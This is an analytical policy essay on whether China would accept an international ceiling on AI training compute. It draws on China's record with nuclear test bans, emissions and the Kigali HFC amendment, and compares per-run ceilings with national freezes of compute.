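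China's position on emissions changed more than its position on warheads, but slowly. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gases for industrialised countries, but none for developing countries, including China. The United States wanted developing countries to make commitments too. China refused, and its delegates said it could not take on duties to reduce emissions until it was a moderately developed country. At the time, China emitted roughly a seventh as much carbon dioxide per person as the United States.

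By the Copenhagen summit of December 2009, China had become the largest annual emitter, though not the largest per person. Just before the summit it offered to cut its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020. An intensity target slows the growth of emissions without capping them. If an economy triples in size and its intensity falls by 45 per cent, its emissions still rise by 65 per cent.

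At the Copenhagen climate talks, China again opposed an absolute cap on its emissions. It also resisted a global goal of halving emissions by 2050, because that goal, minus the cuts rich countries were offering, implied a cap for everyone else. It objected to international verification of measures it paid for itself. As a compromise, developing countries would monitor those measures domestically and discuss the results internationally, under rules that respected their sovereignty.

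In November 2014, Xi and President Obama jointly announced climate targets, and China said its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The Paris Agreement a year later let each country set its own target, which suited Beijing. In 2020 Xi promised that emissions would peak before 2030 and that China would reach carbon neutrality before 2060. In September 2025 he told a UN climate summit that by 2035 China would cut its net emissions of all greenhouse gases to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak.

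China's first absolute emissions target, for 2035, came 28 years after Kyoto. Xi did not say when emissions would peak or at what level, so a higher peak would allow higher emissions in 2035. When he announced the target, China's emissions had roughly levelled off, and its companies led the world in solar panels, batteries and electric cars. The target therefore cost China much less than a cap would have in 1997, and it created demand for products that China sells.

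Xi announced the target while the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement, so China does not always wait for Washington to commit first. But Beijing chose the target itself and would face no penalty for missing it.

### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, are gases used mostly in refrigerators and air conditioners. They replaced chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. Xi and Obama agreed in 2013 to work together on reducing them. In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali added them to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

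The Kigali Amendment sets different schedules for different groups of countries to cut HFCs. Each country's limit is a percentage of its baseline, which is its average HFC use or production over three years plus an allowance for the older chemicals it was replacing.

| Countries | Years for the HFC baseline | First limit | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most rich countries | 2011–2013 | 10 per cent cut in 2019 | 85 per cent cut by 2036 |
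| China and most developing countries | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 80 per cent cut by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 85 per cent cut by 2047 |

China formally accepted the Kigali Amendment in June 2021 and has been under its freeze on HFC production and consumption since 2024. China was already the world's largest HFC producer, so it was not behind in the usual sense. But many of its people were still buying their first air conditioner, and rich countries had been using these gases for longer.

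The 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons is the closest precedent for a national freeze on compute, because it holds a whole country to a fixed total. But it based China's limit on years that were still four to six years away, rather than on its 2016 level. Chinese factories could keep expanding in the meantime, and the larger they grew by the baseline years, the higher the permanent limit would be. The amendment also gave developing countries a larger allowance for older chemicals.

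Other terms helped too. Rich countries pay into a fund that covers much of the extra cost to developing countries. From 2033, members may not trade HFCs with countries outside the agreement, so China, the largest producer, would eventually have lost customers by staying out.

China's compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been imperfect. In 2019, scientists used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of an unexpected rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. The protocol had already banned the gas. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell. Beijing had failed to notice or stop the illegal production, though nothing suggests that it had ordered it.

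### Limits as such, or limits before catching up?

| Limit | China's position when others proposed it | China's answer | Terms that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | 45 tests by the end, against 1,030 for the United States | Signed, stopped testing, did not ratify | A last round of tests; 30 votes for an inspection; all capable states must join |
| Three-way arms talks | About 290 warheads, against more than 6,000 each | Refused, and still refuses | None so far; it asks for deep American cuts first |
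| Greenhouse gases | Low emissions per person | Refused caps for 28 years, then set its own | A self-chosen target, counted from a future peak |
| HFCs | Largest producer, with demand still growing | Accepted | A later baseline, a later freeze and money for poorer countries |

China has accepted three of these four limits in some form, including one that stopped a weapons programme from testing, so it plainly does not refuse limits as such. It is less accurate to say that China refuses limits until it has caught up, because it never came close to the American number of tests, and in 2025 the average person in China still emitted less than the average American.

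China is better described as refusing limits that would bind before it has what its leaders think it needs. This explanation risks being circular, because one could always say afterwards that China signed when it had enough, but some independent evidence supports it. Beijing announced in July 1996 that its nuclear force was effective, and China's emissions had levelled off before it set an absolute target. In 2026 its warhead stockpile was still growing, and it was still refusing to limit it.

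Timing also explains China's response to these limits better than equality does. In three cases China gained time, through extra tests, intensity targets or a later baseline. It declined to discuss limits on warheads, even though an equal cap would have left it free to expand its arsenal.

By the time China accepted each limit, it usually had less to lose by doing so, faced more foreign pressure, or had won better terms. Any of these might have been enough, but four cases are too few to separate these explanations from others.

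### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Waiting worked for China because the other technologies changed slowly. It could refuse an emissions cap in 1997 and adopt one in 2025 while negotiations continued. In September 2026, Amodei was warning about AI dangers six to twelve months away. If governments signed a compute freeze in 2027 on the pattern of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, China's baseline would be based on its chips in 2031 to 2033. By then the models that worried the treaty's sponsors would probably exist, so the late baseline that made the Kigali freeze acceptable to China would defeat the purpose of a freeze on AI.

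It is also harder to say how much AI is enough. A country that wants only to deter a nuclear attack can stop at some number of warheads because more would add little, but one that wants AI for economic growth, as China does, can always use more. Refrigerator makers could switch to other gases and power companies could build solar farms, but AI developers can only partly replace compute with better algorithms.

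A compute ceiling would also have to bind private companies. China could end its nuclear tests with one order to a state programme, but companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek do most of its frontier training, sometimes on chips they rent abroad. Beijing may find these companies easier to limit than this suggests, because it already limits HFCs by giving producers quotas, and far fewer companies can afford a frontier training run than emit carbon dioxide. But the CFC-11 case shows that producers can break a ban even when the central government supports it.

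Verification would be the hardest difference to negotiate around. Distant instruments can detect a nuclear explosion, and banned gases drift across borders, so outsiders can learn a good deal about both without entering China. Sha could therefore reasonably insist that inspections be a last resort. A training run leaves no comparable trace, so inspections would become the ordinary way to verify a compute ceiling. China has historically been least flexible about inspections, and Fu's argument for keeping warhead numbers ambiguous would apply just as well to a count of China's best chips.

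Finally, China could catch up by waiting in the earlier cases. Nobody was rationing its coal when it refused an emissions cap, and its factories could make as much refrigerant as they could sell. But the country most likely to propose a limit on AI already restricts how many advanced chips China can buy. A Chinese leader who rejected a compute ceiling to gain time would have to be confident that China could make the chips itself.

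## How a ceiling at current levels would fare

China's best-known AI scientists have asked governments to register large training runs, monitor data centres and stop developers from building the most dangerous models. None of their joint statements includes a call for a cap on compute. Foreign analysts who have considered a slowdown mostly expect Beijing to refuse one or to demand major concessions in return. How much China would lose depends heavily on the form of the ceiling and on whether the United States kept its chip controls.

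### Chinese scientists who want limits

Senior Chinese and Western researchers have issued joint statements since 2023 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Two of its four founders are Chinese. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University won the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin is a former president of the search company Baidu. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the first statement in English and Chinese. The signatories wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level and to monitor large data centres. Developers training the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators that the models would not cross agreed red lines.

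IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a later meeting in Beijing, would also require registration of training runs above a compute threshold. One of its red lines is AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice six months later, calls for an international regime to prevent models that could cause a global catastrophe. States could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case before training continued. One day they might also verify each other's declarations of large training runs, partly through mechanisms built into chips. A compute ceiling would need nearly all of these measures, as well as a numerical limit on compute.

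The latest statement offers less support for a ceiling. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the scientists concentrated on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and treated loss of control as a more distant challenge. Misuse is a reason to guard access to strong models, which a government can do without limiting their size.

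Several signatories are close to the Chinese government. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, under the statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Two people from a research academy under the industry ministry signed the Shanghai statement in 2025. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, and Xue Lan directs an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua. Zeng, Xue and Yao are among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that summer's World AI Conference that self-improving AI could escape control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

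These people can evidently get a hearing, but that doesn't mean the leadership agrees with them. IDAIS says that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the red lines in Beijing in March 2024, though the organisers had an interest in describing the meeting warmly. Two months later, China did not sign the Seoul statement on risk thresholds, which was less demanding than the red lines.

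Zeng has gone further than the joint statements. MIRI notes that he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. On a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. That is close to the premise missing from China's official texts. On the same panel, Xue complained more mildly that existing agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be. MIRI is an American institute that campaigns for an international halt, and it compiled these remarks to show that China wants to cooperate, so its selection favours the people who are most worried.

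Chinese state media quote other experts. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) relays comments from two whom Global Times interviewed in September. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. Inspections could address Ma's worry about cheating, but no treaty text is likely to satisfy Li, who objects to the proposers' motives.

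### The argument from second place

Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein make the most direct prediction about how China would bargain. They argue that China will not agree to a deal on pacing AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. Their subtitle describes the bargain as trading throttling for pacing.

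The first half of the argument fits what Chinese officials said in September and counts heavily against a national freeze. The second half makes sense if Beijing compares any deal with what it would have without one. A government that expects to overtake the United States has little reason to accept even an equal limit. Washington can improve the deal or make the alternative worse, for instance by further restricting China's access to chips, rented computing power and chipmaking equipment. It could use these controls as both threat and offer by tightening them if Beijing refused and ending them if it signed.

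Beijing can retaliate against a threat like this by restricting rare earths, whose supply it guaranteed in a truce in return for lower tariffs. NDTV reported that, as of September, the Trump administration had held back from harsher action on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies that distil American models.

Washington also has fewer measures left to threaten because it already restricts China's AI industry. Chinese officials might doubt that signing would end the controls. A public threat would make signing humiliating because Beijing has condemned such "unilateral coercive measures" since 2023. The market-access penalty in the 2024 Beijing statement is less provocative because it would apply to every country and depend on an international audit, and Chinese scientists have already signed the statement.

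Chinese suspicion of arms control may be another obstacle. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long Washington and Moscow took to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one anonymous remark, but a strategist who believes arms control helps the stronger power win would see American pressure to accept a ceiling as confirmation of that belief.

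### Refuse, welcome, or sign and hedge

*The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion column in The Brussels Times, predicts that China would refuse a ceiling because its position is improving. China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States and may be able to connect data centres to the grid without a political fight. In America, local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 data-centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and investors are charging AI companies more to borrow. The column argues that a slowdown now would mean China "accepting a ceiling just as its advantages become more clear".

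Electricity only helps a country that has chips to run on it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that domestic chips have never been the main kind used by leading Chinese developers. But it examines models from 2017 to 2024, and Meituan has since trained a very large model entirely on Chinese chips. China is short of advanced chips, while the United States is having trouble with power, finance and public consent. Chinese leaders who expect their shortage to end before the American problems do would want to delay accepting any limit.

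Hardly anyone seems to have publicly predicted that Beijing would welcome a ceiling, though the argument is easy to make. A ceiling stops the leader at a known point and gives any follower below it time to catch up. MIRI comes closest to predicting a welcome, claiming that China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. But most of the official statements it quotes are about cooperation and control, which a government can want without wanting a ceiling.

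China would also lose some benefits if American developers stopped advancing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream. The developers learn from American models, copy techniques already proven in American laboratories, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. With fewer new American models to follow, they would have to do more of the work themselves.

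Beijing might instead sign the treaty and prepare for its collapse. Under a per-run ceiling, it could build as many data centres as it liked and keep every run below the limit, ready to train something much larger if the treaty failed. China could still do this with less total compute than the United States if it pooled enough of what it had. The AI Futures Project's forecast *Why America Wins* gives China 15 per cent of the world's AI compute and assumes that two-thirds of this goes to a single national project. That project would have 10 per cent of the world total, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for the leading American one. American companies could also build up a reserve, and each government would probably suspect the other of preparing to cheat while considering its own reserve prudent.

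### How far behind China is

By October 2026, the top Chinese models scored almost as well on tests as their American rivals. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence as putting the gap at about 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. Sputnik cites a figure of 2.7 per cent from the 2026 Stanford AI Index. These percentages are hard to interpret because models a few points apart on a difficult test can differ a lot in practice.

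China is further behind when the gap is measured in time. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk would add about two months to that, because American companies often keep their best models internal for a while and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The gap in computing power is much larger. ChinaTalk also cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories make up about half of it.

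| What the estimate compares | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores of the best models | China about 3 per cent behind | China Daily |
| Release dates of comparable models | China about seven months behind | ChinaTalk |
| The same, if China could not follow American work | China 13 to 14 months behind | ChinaTalk |
| Compute of the leading laboratories | US about 16 times ahead | ChinaTalk |
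| China's share of world AI compute | About 15 per cent (a scenario's assumption) | AI Futures Project |

The two estimates of China's share of total compute differ. Epoch AI's count of frontier chips would put it at only about 5 per cent, though the estimates may cover different years and kinds of chip.

If every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the lead, IFP's figures imply that each adds a little over three months, because a factor of 16 is four doublings and together they add 13 months. This helps explain ChinaTalk's conclusion that American companies could give up a big share of their compute and probably still keep the lead. The same arithmetic is discouraging for Beijing, because doubling the compute of Chinese laboratories would gain them only about three months.

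The gap could also widen. Anthropic says early evidence shows that new safeguards have cut the data distillers harvest from its models by 90 to 99 per cent, ChinaTalk reports. Anthropic expects people to find ways around the safeguards, and customers who use a model for programming can still see the code it writes. But if the safeguards hold, Chinese developers will lose some of the data that has helped them keep up, and a ceiling that stops the leader will become more attractive to Beijing.

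### A uniform per-run ceiling

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a treaty limits every training run to 5×10^26 operations, the size of the leader's largest run on the day of signing. The follower's largest run is a tenth of that, 5×10^25, and grows fourfold each year, so it reaches the ceiling after about 20 months. Without the treaty, if the leader's runs also grew fourfold each year, the leader would stay ten times ahead.

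The follower therefore does better under this treaty than in a race in which both grow equally fast. Chip controls would slow its progress, and if they held its growth to twofold a year, it would need 40 months to reach the ceiling instead of 20. If it started from about 2×10^25 operations, the estimated size of the largest runs behind released Chinese models, it would need about 28 months even with fourfold annual growth.

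Beijing could accept a ceiling on each training run and still worry about coming second, because a follower that reached the ceiling would still be behind in other ways. A leader with five times as many chips can run five times as many experiments, train more models of the maximum size and serve more customers. It also keeps the experience it gained from reaching the ceiling first. ChinaTalk doubts that a shortage of compute makes Chinese laboratories better at finding efficient algorithms, since companies with more chips can test more ideas.

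This design meets Beijing's demand for equal rights better than the national freeze does, since every developer faces the same limit. It also prevents the leading company from extending its lead by training larger models, which answers part of the complaint about technological monopolies. The other part is about access to chips. If the United States kept its controls, a Chinese official could reasonably say that the treaty gave China a right to train at the ceiling while Washington withheld the chips it needed to do so.

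The ceiling would be compatible with capacity-building but would not advance it by itself. Sponsors could meet the UN demand by taking an agreement between Washington and Beijing to the General Assembly. A limit on training would help preserve human control only if larger runs produce models that people cannot control. Chinese scientists such as Zeng might help persuade their government that they do, although most of the IDAIS red lines concern what a model can do rather than how much compute went into it.

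### A national freeze

Suppose instead that the leader owns 10 units of compute and the follower owns 2 (these numbers are also invented). A freeze keeps the ratio at 5 to 1 for as long as the treaty lasts. How much the follower gives up depends on how fast each side would otherwise have grown. In the table, the leader's stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year without a freeze.

| Follower's growth without a freeze | What would have happened to the 5:1 ratio |
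|---|---|
| 4 times a year | Parity in about three and a half years |
| 3 times a year | Parity in about nine years |
| 2.5 times a year | No change |
| 2 times a year | About 15:1 after five years |

In the second row, the leader's stock would have grown more than 3,000-fold by the time the follower caught up. No chip industry is likely to manage that, so the nine-year figure is an illustration of how slowly a small growth advantage closes a large gap, not a forecast. If the follower started from the 16-to-1 ratio that IFP estimates for the leading laboratories, it would take about 15 years to reach parity at the same growth rates.

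Beijing would lose most from a freeze under the conditions in the first row and gain from one under those in the last. If the chip controls were working and Chinese factories could not make up the shortfall, a freeze would keep China from falling further behind. Chinese leaders could hardly say so in public after insisting that the controls cannot hold China back. The columnist in The Brussels Times expects China's position to improve, and the narrowing gap in test scores has probably encouraged Chinese leaders to expect the same.

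Throttling works through this calculation. If Washington could credibly threaten to cut China's compute growth from 3x a year to 2x, a freeze would protect China rather than being a sacrifice. Beijing would still have two reasons to refuse. It might expect its own chipmakers to restore the growth rate within a few years, and a freeze would commit it by treaty to second place, which Salib and Goldstein think it will never accept.

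A frozen ratio might also matter more than the same ratio does today. While everyone's compute is growing, a follower can match the leader's present position within months by buying chips. With stocks frozen, the follower could close the gap only by finding better algorithms or using its chips more efficiently, and the leader would seek the same improvements with more chips to test them on.

A freeze would fail three of China's five demands, those on equal rights, monopoly and capacity-building. Taking it to the UN would probably give poorer countries a place to oppose it. It has a stronger case on human control, because it would slow the growth of AI use as well as training. But a per-run ceiling could also slow development of the largest models, so Beijing could propose one instead.

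### A freeze with room to grow

A treaty could freeze the leader's compute and let other countries increase theirs. In the same invented example, suppose the leader stays at 10 units and the follower may grow by half each year until it also has 10. The follower would catch up in about four years, compared with nine in a race where its compute tripled each year and the leader's grew 2.5-fold. The world's total would rise from 12 units to 20, so people who wanted all growth to stop would have to accept an increase of two-thirds. The treaty could set aside further allowances for countries that had few chips.

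An allowance is of little use to a country that cannot obtain chips. If controls stayed in place and domestic factories could increase the follower's stock by only 10% a year, the follower would have 2.9 units after four years instead of 10. This design therefore depends more than the others on relief from chip controls, and the details of that relief would determine whether Beijing accepted it.

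AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes one form of relief. The United States would sell China chips while keeping a fixed lead in compute, rather than the largest lead possible, and would tie the quality of the exports to what China can make for itself. Chinese companies would get more chips, but the policy would be designed to keep China second. Beijing would probably regard it as a version of the national freeze in which China's compute could grow.

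Beijing's response would also depend on which export controls were eased. AI Frontiers says Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, so permission to buy Nvidia chips might satisfy Alibaba or DeepSeek. Planners who want self-sufficiency would care more about access to chipmaking machines. Washington would find the controls on those machines hardest to give up, because machines cannot easily be taken back.

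The two governments would then have to agree on whether shipments or inspections came first. Washington could restore export controls within days of a dispute, so Beijing would want chips or machines before it opened its data centres. Washington would want to inspect the data centres first, since it could not recover chips after delivery. Shipping in small instalments might solve this, with each round of inspections followed by another shipment. China's arms-control record suggests that the inspections would be harder to negotiate than the shipments.

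Of the three designs, this one comes closest to Beijing's demands on paper. It offers a route to equality, eases the restrictions China complains about, and can include capacity-building for the Global South. But the United States would have to stay at its current level while its main rival catches up. Washington looks more likely than Beijing to refuse it, since Amodei wanted to preserve the American lead even while calling for a slower pace, and Trump rejects global limits altogether.

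Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from July that is less demanding than a freeze, a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China in which companies in several countries would scale up gradually over perhaps a decade instead of a year. China could keep building data centres under this plan, so it would conflict less with the 2025 Action Plan. But if everyone slowed by the same proportion, the ratio between the two countries' compute would not change, and Beijing would have the same objection as to a freeze.

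### What Beijing could quote

Chinese diplomats could cite official phrases to justify accepting or rejecting any of these proposals. The last two columns are inferences about what they would probably do.

| Design | Phrases for yes | Phrases for no | If chip controls stay | If chip controls end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform per-run ceiling | "Equal rules"; "always under human control" | "Equal opportunities"; no "unilateral coercive measures" | Refuse, or demand their removal first | Negotiate seriously, especially over inspections |
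| National freeze | "Always under human control" | No "new historical injustice in AI"; "equal rights" | Refuse, unless China expects to fall further behind | Refuse, because China could now catch up |
| Freeze with allowances and chip relief | "Fair distribution of AI infrastructure" | "Right of all countries to independent development" | Refuse, because the allowances would be empty | Probably the most favourable answer |

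Ending the controls makes a per-run ceiling more acceptable to China, because Chinese companies could reach the limit sooner, but it makes a national freeze less acceptable, because China would be giving up faster growth. If an American negotiator offered chip relief in return for a freeze, the relief would therefore lose most of its value once the treaty was signed, unless the treaty also let China's total compute rise.

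The phrase about human control appears in two rows because it does not depend on how a treaty divides compute. The phrases Beijing could use to refuse are more specific, and most of them would no longer support a refusal if the limit were equal and China could get the chips. "Independent development" would still support one, because a government can cite it against any outside inspection. If Beijing kept using that phrase after winning concessions on chips, that would suggest its real objection was to inspection.

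Some analysts think it is too early for a treaty like this. At a Brookings Institution discussion in October, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was not yet a suitable framework. According to China Daily, he thought the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the data that such negotiations need. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting by sharing limited information about incidents, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favoured technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control.

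The missing data would affect some designs more than others. To set a per-run ceiling at today's level, negotiators would need to know only the size of the largest training run so far, though the company that ran it might not want to disclose it. For either kind of freeze, they would need an agreed count of the AI chips in every country it covered.
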